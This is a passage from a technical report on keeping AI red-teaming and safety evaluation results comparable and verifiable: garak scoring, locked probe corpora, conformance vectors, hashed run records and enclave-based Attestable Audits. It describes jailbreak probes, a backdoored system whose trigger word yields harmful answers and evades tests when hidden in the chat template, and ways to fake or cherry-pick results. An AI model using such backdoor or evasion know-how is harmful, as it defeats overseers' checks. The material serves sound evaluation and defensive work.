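Users still wanted a single number, and in January 2026 the developers added one, the Tier-Based Score Aggregate (TBSA). The developer who proposed it, leondz (2025), in *reporting*, rejected a percentage because 100% would suggest that a system was fully secure, which garak can never show. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* gives the calculation:

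1. Grade each pair of probe and detector from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on its pass rate and once on how it compares with other models. Keep the lower grade.
2. Take the harmonic mean of the grades in Tier 1, the most important probes, and do the same for Tier 2. Ignore the lower tiers.
3. Average the two means, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2, and round to one decimal place.

The harmonic mean gives low grades extra influence. Suppose Tier 1 has four pairs, all graded 4, and Tier 2 also averages 4, for a TBSA of 4.0. A new release adds one Tier 1 pair, on which the model gets a 1. The Tier 1 mean falls to 2.5 and the TBSA to 3.0. The developers want new failures to be this visible, and they expect scores to fall with later garak releases.

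The documentation states that "No garak score is stable over time" and tells users to compare TBSA scores only between runs with the same version and configuration. Rubinlake advises against relying on pass rates more than six months old.

### Comparing a model with a reference set

A pass rate of 40% may be good if most other models do worse. garak therefore compares each result with those of a reference set, which it calls a "bag" of models. According to garak's *Calibration*, the developers look for recent models of various sizes, prefer open weights, and include no more than two models from the same provider. For each pair of probe and detector, they calculate the mean pass rate μ and the standard deviation σ across the set. A model with pass rate *p* then gets the relative score

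*z* = (*p* − μ) / σ

A score above +1 means "much better than average". If all the reference models get the same result, σ is zero and the formula fails, so garak sets a minimum value for σ.

The documentation gives no schedule for renewing the set of reference models. Older models make the comparison too easy, but frequent renewal makes runs hard to compare. The current set appears to date from May 2025, with no sign of a replacement by early December 2026. A newer probe has no relative score until someone runs it on the reference models.

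Even small corrections to the calibration data can change a model's rating. An update to the garak calibration file, dated May 27, 2025, added 18 probe-detector pairs and changed the averages for five existing pairs. The new averages are consistent with adding one model's missing results, which would bring the total from 22 models to 23. For one jailbreak probe, the mean rose from 36.7% to 39.5% and the standard deviation from 31.2 to 33.2 percentage points. A model that passed 70% of the time would have dropped from *z* = 1.06 to *z* = 0.92 and would no longer have counted as "much better than average".

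Changes like this are easy to undo if an evaluation digest gives the pass rate and names the reference set, because anyone can then recalculate *z* with either set of averages.

### How a 5% failure rate becomes 10%

Adding probes has a larger effect on an overall failure rate. In an invented example, version 1.0 of a suite has 40 probes with 25 attempts each, and a model fails 50 of the 1,000 attempts, or 5%. Version 1.1 adds ten probes, also with 25 attempts each. The model's results on the old probes stay the same, but it fails 75 of the 250 new attempts.

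| Probes | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shared probes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 new probes | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| All 50 probes in version 1.1 | 1,250 | 125 | 10% |

A reader who saw only the two overall scores would conclude that the model had become twice as likely to fail. Reporting the shared and new probes separately shows that the failure rate on the shared probes is still 5% and that the new probes exposed a weakness version 1.0 did not measure. The 10% is correct for version 1.1, but it is not comparable to the overall score from version 1.0.

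Adding probes can also hide worse performance. Suppose that version 1.1 had instead added 40 easy probes, and that a newer model failed 80 of the 1,000 shared attempts and none of the 1,000 new ones. Its overall failure rate would be 4%, which looks better than the old model's 5%, even though its failure rate on the shared probes would be 8%.

Results from rerunning the shared probes would also vary by chance. They would vary more than results from 1,000 independent attempts, because attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

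The shared probes also become less informative with age. Developers train their models against well-known jailbreaks, as Rubinlake notes, so a falling failure rate on old public prompts may show only that a model has learned to resist those prompts. The new probes are a better guide to current attacks, but there are no earlier results to compare them with. A publisher should therefore report failure rates for both sets, even if the rate on the new probes is worse.

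### Why a changed detector is harder to handle

Adding a probe does not change earlier results, but changing a detector can alter the results of every probe that uses it. There may then be no unaffected probes to compare.

The effect can be large even if the new detector seems almost as accurate. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers and 950 safe ones. The old detector catches 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so it reports about 55 failures. The new detector catches the same 90% but wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers, so it reports about 93. The reported failure rate rises from 5.5% to 9.3% because of the additional false alarms.

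garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers measure such errors. They run detectors on answers that people or language models have already labeled, and calculate precision (the share of flagged answers that are real hits) and recall (the share of real hits that the detector flags). They have not tested every detector this way. Where the measurements exist, garak uses them to widen or shift its confidence intervals. That correction works only if the labeled answers resemble the ones in the scan.

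Re-scoring the stored outputs is a more direct solution. Suppose that an evaluator tests an old model with the old detector and gets a 5% failure rate, then tests its successor with the new detector and gets 6%. Running both detectors on both sets of 1,000 outputs might give these results:

| Outputs | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 failures | 90 failures |
| New model | 20 failures | 60 failures |

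The published figures are the top left and bottom right cells, and comparing them makes the new model look slightly worse. The detectors give different failure counts, but in either column the new model has 30 fewer failures than the old one.

If only the threshold has changed, the evaluator can recalculate the results from the detector's stored scores. If the detector has changed, the evaluator needs the outputs themselves and a working copy of the old or the new detector. If the publisher kept only the totals, the evaluator has to rerun the old model, which its developer may already have withdrawn.

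Some garak results depend on outside services, which their providers can change at any time. leondz lists these services among the things that affect a score, with the comment "who knows". An outsider may be unable to recover the old version of a service but can still submit both sets of outputs to the current version on the same day. The same approach works when a model judge has changed, although the judge's verdicts may vary between runs.

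Re-scoring is less complete for adaptive probes. If a detector's verdict determines the next prompt or ends the conversation early, a different detector would have produced a different conversation. The evaluator can re-score the conversation that took place, but would need to rerun the probe to see what would have happened with the new detector.

### What an evaluation digest has to record

To tell these changes apart, an outsider needs separate fields for the probes, the detectors and the calculations that follow:

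| Field | Change it reveals |
|---|---|
| Suite version, with the name and content hash of every probe that ran | Added, removed or edited probes |
| Detector used for each probe, with its version and hash | A changed scoring rule |
| Threshold for a hit | A stricter or looser reading of the same scores |
| Attempts, unscoreable outputs and failures for each pair of probe and detector | More attempts or missing results |
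| Model version, system prompt and sampling settings | A change in the system under test |
| Summary formula and its version | A switch from a mean to a quartile, for example |
| Name and date of the reference set | New averages behind a relative score |
| Hash of the stored outputs | A rerun instead of a re-scoring |

In the 5% to 10% example, an outsider would find 40 matching probe hashes and ten new ones, and could calculate both failure rates from the counts. If all the probe hashes and the output hash matched but a detector hash differed, the publisher must have re-scored the old outputs.

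The content hashes are necessary because a probe's prompts can change while its name, such as FutureTense, stays the same. A permanent identifier for each version of a probe would make the matching simpler. If a probe generates its own prompts, they will differ from run to run, so the hash has to cover the probe's code and any model it uses to generate them. The hash for a classifier-based detector has to cover the classifier's weights.

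A single checksum is more compact but less informative. garak's TBSA tool prints one, and if the checksums of two runs differ, their scores are not comparable. The checksum does not show whether the cause was one extra probe, which is easy to separate out, or a new detector. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, which covers software for filtering AI inputs and outputs, similarly assigns each score to a "cohort" defined by details such as the revision of the test data, and treats two scores as comparable only if their cohorts are equal. Applying this rule to whole suites would prevent the false comparison between 5% and 10%, but also the valid comparison on the 40 shared probes. An evaluation digest could avoid this by applying the rule to each pair of probe and detector separately.

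If a detector calls an outside service, the digest can record the service's name, its stated version and the date, but not a hash of its software, because the publisher has never seen it. Two digests could therefore match in every field even if the service had changed between the runs. The specification should require publishers to mark such results so that a verifier can report that it cannot confirm they used the same scoring rule.

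## Locked probe corpora: keeping old results checkable as probes are added

Listing the hash of every probe in an evaluation digest helps an outsider only if the probes remain available and unchanged. Two papers from June 2026 set rules for this. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) sent 17 probes to simulated language-model applications to test which safeguards stop which attacks. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) reused those 17, added a separate set of 23 for web applications, and turned each successful attack into a draft rule for security monitoring software.

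Both sets are locked probe corpora. A locked probe corpus is a published JSON file of probes with these rules:

- Each probe has a permanent identifier, such as a01-idor-basket-001.
- The author computes a hash of the file when locking it, and any claim about results must include that hash.
- A change to a probe's input, or to the sign that an attack has worked, requires a new identifier. The ending 001 becomes 002.
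- The old identifier stays on record.
- Adding probes raises the version from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, for example. Retiring a probe or giving its identifier a new meaning requires a new major version, such as 2.0.0.

In the language-model corpus, each probe also has its own hash, computed from its canonical JSON. The program that sends the probes checks this hash before each request, so an altered probe fails immediately. Without the check, an accidental edit to a prompt could look like a change in the model.

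Maiorano committed the corpus and its hash to a version-control repository before the first run. Anyone reading the repository's history could then see later changes made to fit the results.

### What a locked corpus leaves open

The 17-probe corpus also includes predictions of how each probe will fare against four simulated applications with different safeguards. Maiorano predicted at least one successful attack in 12 of the 20 combinations of application and attack category, but three of the 12 had none. All three involved an application that limits how many requests a user can send per second. The limit was meant to control costs, but it also blocked unrelated attacks that arrived in quick succession.

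Maiorano left the predictions unchanged and reported a recall of 0.75 (nine of the 12 expected results had appeared). Rewriting the other three predictions afterward would have raised the recall to 1.00 and hidden the mistake.

The hashes cover the probes but not everything else that affects a result. In a separate test, Maiorano sent 60 prompts and 300 paraphrases to the same applications. The two applications with request limits seemed to block at least 98%. With a 0.3-second delay between requests, one blocked nothing, and the other blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the paraphrases. The prompts were identical in both runs, so an evaluation digest should also record how fast the evaluator sent them.

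One of the 17 probes sent a badly formed request, so the application always answered with an error. Maiorano fixed the problem, but the identifier still ends in 001. The rules required changing it to 002 if the fix altered the probe's entry in the corpus, but not if it altered only the program that sends the probes. Maiorano calls the problem a measurement bug, which suggests that only the program changed, but the program is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check.

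The identifiers also vary in spelling. The same jailbreak probe seems to appear as llm01-jb-dan-001 in one paper, and as jb-dan-001 and p_llm01_dan_001 in the other. Software that matches identifiers exactly would count these as three probes. A specification for evaluation digests should therefore require the exact string from the corpus file, and a verifier should also compare the probe's hash.

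A model's answers can vary between runs even when the probes are locked. Over five runs, the web probes succeeded 8 times in every run, while the language-model probes succeeded 8, 8, 8, 10 and 8 times. With only 17 probes, two more successes raise the success rate from 47% to 59%.

A result may also apply only to the exact wording in the corpus. A filter that searched for known jailbreak phrases blocked every jailbreak in the 17-probe corpus. On the larger set of prompts, it blocked 20% of the jailbreaks and 5% of their paraphrases.

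### Re-scoring saved exploits in MobileCybench

Larger suites cannot realistically avoid corrections after the first results. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in 13 Android applications. Each agent submits an exploit, a program that attacks the application. The evaluators replay it on a fresh copy, and automated checks then inspect the result. One check reads a phone's location from a home-automation server and triggers if the exploit has changed it.

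The paper calls its 495 checks "probes", but they judge results, as garak's detectors do. Changing a check can change only how the result is judged, not the agent's task.

Before the scored runs, Zhang and colleagues decided which security properties to check. Of 500 runs, 124 triggered at least one check, and 34 different checks were triggered. They later edited five of the 34, without broadening what any check accepts. After each edit, they re-scored every saved exploit that had touched the check. One trigger came back after they dealt with an infrastructure fault, and another disappeared after they tightened a check, so the headline count stayed the same.

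That net change of zero combines two changes, and if they affected different agents, one agent's score rose and another's fell. An evaluation digest should therefore list every changed result, not only the difference in the total. The count of five also leaves out edits to checks that never triggered, though fixing a check that should have triggered could also change a score. All the published scores come from the final version of the checks, which limits the harm.

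Saving the exploits also makes it easier to add checks. The researchers had 24 working exploits of their own for known vulnerabilities, and 19 of them triggered at least one check written for the application. Of the five that did not, four exposed gaps that a new check or more test data could close. Once someone writes the missing check, the researchers can apply it to every saved exploit without running an agent again. Adding a prompt to a suite of prompts does require new runs, because the old models never answered it.

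A new or edited check may also trigger when nothing has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by replaying an exploit that does nothing in all 25 combinations of application and attack type, and no check triggered. Repeating this test after every edit would be a sensible rule for other suites.

The checks are public, but outsiders cannot repeat the re-scoring. The researchers withhold the agents' exploits and run logs because these could help someone attack the tested versions of the applications.

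### Reporting what an older version did not test

A growing suite also has to show which attacks failed and which nobody tried. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) does this for systems that split a language model between a user's device and a server. The device keeps the text, runs the model's first layers, and sends the server only intermediate numbers. The attacks try to reconstruct the text from those numbers. Because the suite records the messages, researchers can run a new attack on the same data as the old ones.

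The suite judges a defense by the strongest attack against it:

*L* = max over attacks *a* of 100 × [*U*(*p*ₐ, *n*ₐ) − *b*ₐ]

Here *p*ₐ is the share of tokens that attack *a* recovers, *n*ₐ is the number of tokens scored, and *U* is an upper confidence bound on the share. The baseline *b*ₐ is the share an attacker would recover by always guessing the most common token. A defense can pass only if *L* is at most one percentage point. It also needs at least three runs with different random seeds, and a linked test without the defense in which the same family of attack exceeds the threshold.

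Since *L* is a maximum, adding an attack can raise it but never lower it. A defense that passed against ten attacks may fail when an eleventh is added, so a pass means little unless the version of the attack set is stated. Politis and Pappas create a new version whenever the attack set or scoring rule changes, and keep earlier results under the old one.

They also added a published attack, BiSR, to a finished experiment on an undefended GPT-2. In the main setting, BiSR recovered 93.21% of the tokens, while the strongest existing attack had recovered 97.38%. In each of the four settings, another attack did better than BiSR, so the highest recovery rates stayed the same.

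A separate coverage report marks each threat as covered, partial, unmeasured or out of scope. An attack that crashes does not count as one the system resisted, and if no attack produced a valid measurement, the result is unmeasured. An evaluation digest could use the same marks when a suite grows, so a threat added in version 1.1 would be "unmeasured" for a model tested only with version 1.0.

Politis and Pappas reviewed the evidence for 64 of the suite's modules. The public software now has 65, and they state that the extra one is outside the reviewed set. They have also renamed the suite, formerly LLM-Attacker, but some identifiers and stored files keep the old name, and the experimental files keep their original hashes. Updating the name inside those files would have changed the hashes and made old results harder to check.

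### Which additions need new test vectors

These projects manage changes to tests of AI systems, but none has a conformance corpus for verifiers of evaluation digests. The author inferred the procedure in the rest of this section from how these projects work, and nobody has tried it.

Maiorano's rule generator uses 23 templates, most of them for a particular category of attack. Adding probes to an existing category requires no new template, but adding a category does. If the template is missing, the generator produces no rule, and the only sign of the gap is a count of skipped findings.

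Verifiers are similar because they read the fields in a record and recompute the results without interpreting the prompts. If the three-probe suite from the earlier example gains a fourth probe, p4, with the usual counts of attempts and failures, the arithmetic stays the same, so the corpus needs no new vector.

This holds only if the existing vectors are varied enough. If they all contain three probes, a verifier that can handle only three would pass. Adding probes can also trigger rare cases in the arithmetic, such as the rounding tie described earlier. With four decimal places, a tie can occur only if the number of probes is a multiple of 32, so a suite that grows from 31 probes to 32 could expose a bug that none of its earlier records could have triggered.

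A new type of result changes what a valid record can contain, so it needs a written rule, at least one valid vector, and an invalid vector for each likely mistake.

### Adding a "not run" result

Maiorano's experiments show why a specification might need such a type. The first series of repeated runs used up the model's daily token allowance after the second run, and the remaining runs produced misleading numbers. If a record allows only attempts and failures, an evaluator has no good way to report a probe that never ran. Leaving the probe out hides the missing run, and entering zero failures makes the probe look like a pass.

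Suppose that version 1.0 of a specification allows only the two counts and that version 1.1 adds the status "not_run". The new rules could be:

1. A probe's entry must contain either "attempts" and "failures" or the status "not_run", and must not contain both.
2. The record must have exactly one entry for every probe in the suite version it names.
3. The verdict must be "fail" if any probe failed. Otherwise, it must be "incomplete" if any probe did not run, and "pass" if all of them ran.

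To apply rule 2, the verifier needs the suite's list of probes, which it can take from a locked corpus after checking the file's hash. Rule 3 makes the new status less useful for cheating. A publisher who saw p4 fail could still report it as not run, and no verifier could detect this from the record, but the verdict would be "incomplete" rather than "pass".

A record under these rules might look like this, with its hash and signature left out:

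```
{"spec": "1.1", "suite": "demo-1.1.0", "model": "model-y",
 "probes": [
  {"id": "p1-001", "attempts": 20, "failures": 0},
  {"id": "p2-001", "attempts": 20, "failures": 0},
  {"id": "p3-001", "attempts": 20, "failures": 0},
  {"id": "p4-001", "status": "not_run"}],
 "verdict": "incomplete"}
```

Five vectors cover the most likely mistakes. Each one starts from this record.

| Vector | Change to the record | Required outcome | Fault it exposes |
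|---|---|---|---|
| valid-001 | None | Accept | Rejecting any record in which a probe did not run |
| valid-002 | p2 has 3 failures, verdict is "fail" | Accept | Expecting "incomplete" even when a probe failed |
| invalid-001 | Verdict is "pass" | Reject: wrong verdict | Counting an unrun probe as passed |
| invalid-002 | p4 also has 20 attempts and 3 failures | Reject: conflicting fields | Reading the status and ignoring the counts |
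| invalid-003 | p4 is missing, verdict is "pass" | Reject: missing probe | Trusting the record's own list of probes |

The invalid records need new hashes and signatures, as in the earlier rounding example. The table also gives a reason for each rejection, as *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* recommends.

Next, two programmers from different organizations write verifiers from the text and run them on the old and new vectors. They should also exchange records they produced themselves, because the five vectors miss at least one case. If the token allowance runs out after eight of the 20 attempts at p4, with no failures, one programmer may treat p4 as passed while the other treats it as not run. The three rules allow either reading, so the specification needs a fourth, for example that a probe with too few attempts and no failures makes the verdict "incomplete". That rule needs two more vectors,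 one with no failures in eight attempts and one with a single failure, which must still lead to "fail".

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions such as financial transfers, has a comparable requirement. Its highest conformance level requires a published corpus, an independently specified verifier, and evidence that implementations reach the same decisions for the same reasons, though they need not record those reasons in identical bytes. A specification for evaluation digests could likewise require verifiers to agree exactly on the record's canonical form, the verdict and the reason code, while letting the rest of their output vary. The proposal's prototype includes a separately implemented verifier, but testing with independently developed implementations is left to future work.

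Once the two verifiers agree, the maintainers release version 1.1 of the specification with the enlarged corpus and list the new vectors in the release notes. The old vectors stay in the corpus, each labeled with the specification version it tests, and the existing 1.0 records stay unchanged.

### What an old verifier does with the new record

A verifier written for version 1.0 cannot check a 1.1 record, so it should report "unsupported version". Calling the record invalid would wrongly suggest that the publisher had made a mistake.

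A carelessly written verifier might not check the version. If it also treats a missing failure count as zero, a common shortcut in Python, it will count p4 as passed. It would then reject the record that correctly says "incomplete", because it computed a different verdict, and accept the false record in vector invalid-001.

The 1.0 corpus can prevent this by including a record with a version number far in the future, such as 99.0, and requiring the outcome "unsupported version". This vector has to be in the corpus from the beginning, because adding it with version 1.1 would not help people still using an old verifier that nobody updates.

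*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for records of AI decisions, puts the protocol's version and the record type at the start of the bytes it hashes. If someone relabels a record from an older version, the hash no longer matches, and the verifier must not try other versions until one fits. As with any hash, a forger could recompute it, so a signature is still necessary.

Abak also lets publishers add optional extensions, which a verifier marks as "not evaluated" if it does not recognize them. "Not run" could not be an optional extension because it affects the verdict.

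### Scores for conversations

Multi-turn probes, which attack a model over several messages, would need a similar addition. The specification first has to define what counts as an attempt. If three of 20 five-turn conversations each contain one unsafe answer, the failure rate is 15% per conversation but 3% per turn.

If the rule counts conversations, a valid vector would contain these 20 conversations with three failures. One invalid vector would contain the same conversations with an attempt count of 100, and another could record a failure at turn seven of a five-turn conversation. The corpus also needs a conversation that ends early because the attack worked. A verifier that always expects five turns would wrongly reject it.

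### Wrong vectors and retired probes

If a vector contradicts a clear rule, correcting the corpus is enough. If the rule can be read two ways, changing the vector would effectively change the rule without announcing it, so the specification needs a new version.

Maiorano's rules for probes also work for correcting vectors. The maintainers publish the corrected vector under a new identifier, mark the old one as withdrawn, and keep both files. A public list of errata gives the reason and the affected versions. If they edited the old file instead, two verifiers could both be listed as passing vector 014 after giving opposite answers. A verifier that passed the incorrect vector probably contains the corresponding bug, so its developers need to know about the correction and retest.

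Software should not have to keep satisfying a withdrawn vector whose expected outcome was wrong, because a conformance vector's outcome is supposed to follow from the rule. Maiorano's three mistaken predictions differ because they were forecasts of how a system would behave, and keeping them shows how accurate the forecasts were.

Maintainers might retire a probe because the service it depends on has closed, or because every current model passes it. Old evaluation digests that used the probe should remain checkable, so the suite can keep a short entry with the probe's identifier, its hash, the last version that included it, and the reason for its removal. Even if the maintainers have to delete the prompt itself, someone with an archived copy can still check it against the hash.

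Maiorano allows a new major version to give an old identifier to a different probe. A stricter rule would never allow an identifier to be reassigned, because people often cite a probe without its corpus version. The conformance corpus can test retirement with two vectors, both of them records that include the retired probe. The record that names the old suite must pass, and the one that names the new suite must fail.

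### Who may approve a change

Bousetouane's procedure for changing EIO-Agents is the most detailed among these projects. Any change of meaning, such as a new predicate, scoring rule or record field, starts with a public proposal that lists the affected identifiers and describes the effect on existing records and their hashes. The public has at least 14 days to comment. The change also needs a working implementation with regenerated reference records, and then the maintainers' approval, before it enters a new release.

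The maintainers make the final decision. Public comment makes a self-serving change easier to notice but does not prevent it. For evaluation digests, approval could depend on what a change affects:

- The suite's maintainers can add a probe that uses existing fields on their own.
- A new or corrected vector for a clear rule should also need agreement from the developer of an independent verifier.
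- A change to which records are valid should need a comment period and approval from more than one organization. A developer whose published verdict would change should not have the deciding vote.

A fixed comment period would be too slow for some corrections. If a bug lets forged records pass, the maintainers should be able to release a vector for it as soon as the affected developers have a fix. The vector tests an existing rule, so it does not change which records are valid.

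### Frozen releases and continuous updates

Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute, changes much more often than Maiorano's corpora. The institute's *Task Versioning* gives every task a version with a number and a letter, such as 3-D. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the data, prompts or scoring. The letter goes up when a change could break the commands people use to run the task. Neither part ever goes down, so when the number goes up, 1-C becomes 2-C, not 2-A.

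The institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that people who ignore these versions may mistake a change in the test for progress in the model. Its *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old version to reproduce earlier results. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* requires contributors to describe each change that affects users and to name the evaluation concerned.

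A task's version number is easy to understand, but it changes only if somebody notices that an edit affects the results. A hash changes automatically with any edit, even a harmless correction to a description. An evaluation digest should contain both, so that the hash reveals every change and the version number records how important the maintainers thought it was. Comparing results on the old probes after a task gains new ones still requires an identifier for each probe.

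| Project | Size | What stays fixed | How a change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's corpora | 17 and 23 probes | The whole file | New probe identifiers and file version |
| MobileCybench | 495 checks | The properties under test | Version history and re-scored exploits |
| LLM-Attack Suite | 64 reviewed modules | The reviewed set and its results | New versions of attack sets and scoring rules |
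| Inspect Evals | More than 200 tasks | Each numbered release | New task version and a changelog entry |

A small frozen release is the easiest to check. An outsider needs one file and one hash, and can read all 17 probes in an afternoon. But its faults remain until the next release, and it cannot include attacks discovered after it was frozen.

Continuous updates fix faults sooner and keep up with new attacks, but they produce many versions. The institute released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) on September 25 and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on November 23, eight version numbers in 59 days. Two evaluators who test the same model a month apart could easily use different releases by accident. The institute now accepts code for the library only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can publish an evaluation themselves and list it in a public register.

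Suite maintainers can combine the two approaches by developing continuously and freezing a release every few months for use in evaluation digests. Evaluators would run the frozen release for comparison and report results from newer probes separately. The conformance corpus can change less often than the frozen releases, because most new probes use existing fields. If every suite update required a new corpus, verifier developers would have to retest their software about once a week, and many would probably stop retesting.

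## Attestable Audits and sealed test sets: checking results when the model or the probes are secret

An evaluation digest can be correctly signed and scored and still describe a run that never took place or that used a different model. *MemStrata*, one of the papers that acknowledge this, adds that asking a provider for a model by name does not establish which weights the provider ran.

Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that nothing at the major conferences links the numbers in a paper to a computation that actually ran. They print two tables of results, ask the reader which one is real, and then reveal that they invented both.

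An outsider could expose an invented result by rerunning the probes on the model, but developers often keep the model secret and evaluators often keep the probes secret. When either is secret, the outsider has to rely on evidence about the original run.

### A different model behind the same name

Testing a system from outside does not reliably reveal which model it uses. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, altered AI systems one component at a time, such as the model, the system prompt or the tool descriptions. A rule-based scorer accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs and 97.6% of the originals', while a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 94.1% and 99.7%. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B raised the acceptance rate from 92.8% to 100%, so a high score is not evidence that the named model produced the outputs.

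The paper also derives a limit on what such tests can detect. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' output distributions on the test prompts, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For any test that uses *N* samples,

|P(flags the altered system) − P(flags the original)| ≤ *N*ε

If ε is 0.001, a test with 100 prompts can be at most 10 percentage points more likely to flag the altered system than the original. If ε is zero, the test is no more likely to flag the altered system, however many prompts it uses. Su and colleagues came close to this case with a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test, but gave harmful answers to 81% of 58 prompts containing the trigger.

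Comparing component hashes caught this change because the system prompt was one of the hashed components. When the researchers put the instruction in the chat template (the text that marks each speaker's turn), which was not hashed, the system passed both the hash check and the ordinary tests. An evaluation digest therefore needs hashes for the whole system, including the template and sampling settings.

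The researchers computed the hashes on systems they controlled. An outsider has only the developer's word that the listed hashes describe the system that ran.

### Recording a run as it happens

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool that records a computation while it runs. The user types "kveritas run" before the usual command. K-Veritas saves the printed output, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and graphics-card use every second. It sends a hash of the complete record to a separate service, which signs the hash with a key the user never holds. Editing a result afterward would invalidate the signature.

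K-Veritas also addresses selective reporting. A model that fails a probe 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing all 20 attempts in a run. An evaluator who does five such runs has an 89% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could publish an authentic digest of that run alone. The K-Veritas service logs every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the final report gives the number of runs and how many the author kept. One public record, of a small language model's training, lists one run and one kept.

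The count leaves out runs made without K-Veritas. An evaluator could search privately for a random seed that gives a clean result, then repeat that run with K-Veritas on. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the seed after the evaluator had fixed everything else.

The recorder also runs on the author's own computer, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that anyone who controls the operating system can feed it false readings. If the model runs on a provider's servers, K-Veritas can record the program that sends the prompts but not the model that answers them.

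### How an Attestable Audit works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, instead run the test inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed-off area of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The design is for a developer who will not share the model, an auditor who will not show the developer the tests, and a cloud computer that belongs to neither. The procedure has six steps:

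1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image. The hardware measures the firmware and image by hashing them. The enclave also creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs the key and measurements together.
3. The developer and auditor each check the hardware vendor's signature and compare the measurements with those of the public image.
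4. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the tests on the model and produces a single overall result.
6. The hardware signs an attestation that links the hash of the model, the hash of the tests, and the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

An outsider can check the attestation without seeing the model or the tests. They verify the vendor's signature, rebuild the public image from its source code, and confirm that its measurements match. Then they compare the two hashes and the result with those in the evaluation digest.

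The outsider now knows that a model with a certain hash got this result, but not whether the same model answers the public's questions. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the public service also runs in an enclave. The enclave refuses to load a model with a different hash, and every answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model.

The paper also has a small discrepancy between its text and its pseudocode. In the text, the attestation covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and tests to the signing step and publishes the result separately. A programmer who followed the pseudocode literally would leave the result unsigned, and anyone could change it. To catch this error, a conformance corpus should include a valid attestation with an altered result, which every verifier must reject.

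### What the prototype cost and measured

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers). The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. They also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

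| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with a GPU that supports secure computing, but they did not test one.

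The enclave itself had little effect on the scores. The lower accuracy came mainly from compressing the model and limiting how much text it could process at once. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, too close to show a real difference.

An attested score for a compressed model may not hold for the full model. The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, but this does not establish that the two behave alike, and their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points. An evaluation digest should therefore name the version that ran and give its hash.

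### Trusting the hardware

An Attestable Audit replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon. The parties can repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware, so a reader needs to trust only one vendor. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the secret model and tests, and a flaw in any enclave could expose both.

Researchers have broken such hardware by inferring secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, by attacking protected virtual machines with malicious interrupts, and by causing processors to misidentify which part of memory they were using. An attacker who can falsify the measurements or steal the signing key can attest to a run that never happened.

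The measurements identify the firmware and software image, so a verifier can refuse versions with known flaws. It needs a current list of those versions, so an attestation that passed last year may fail today. A specification should require the verifier to report which list it used. The corpus could then include an attestation that passes against one list and fails against another.

An attestation also does not show that the published run was the only one. The paper's security analysis excludes attackers who block messages. A developer who controls the enclave's network connection could stop a bad result from reaching the log and start again. In the prototype, MMLU accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across three processor setups that ran the same compressed model. Attestable Audits attributes this variation to random sampling, so a developer could gain a few points by repeating the run.

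The enclave already publishes a signed statement to the log when it starts. A specification could require a second entry, with the hashes of the model and tests, before the first prompt runs. Anyone could then see from the log if an audit began but no result was reported.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

Zero-knowledge proofs let others check a secret model's outputs without relying on secure hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each output, the developer then creates a proof that the committed weights produce it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

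Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, use a method called sum-check, which shows how checking can take less work than the computation itself. Suppose a prover claims that the formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier can check it without calculating all four:

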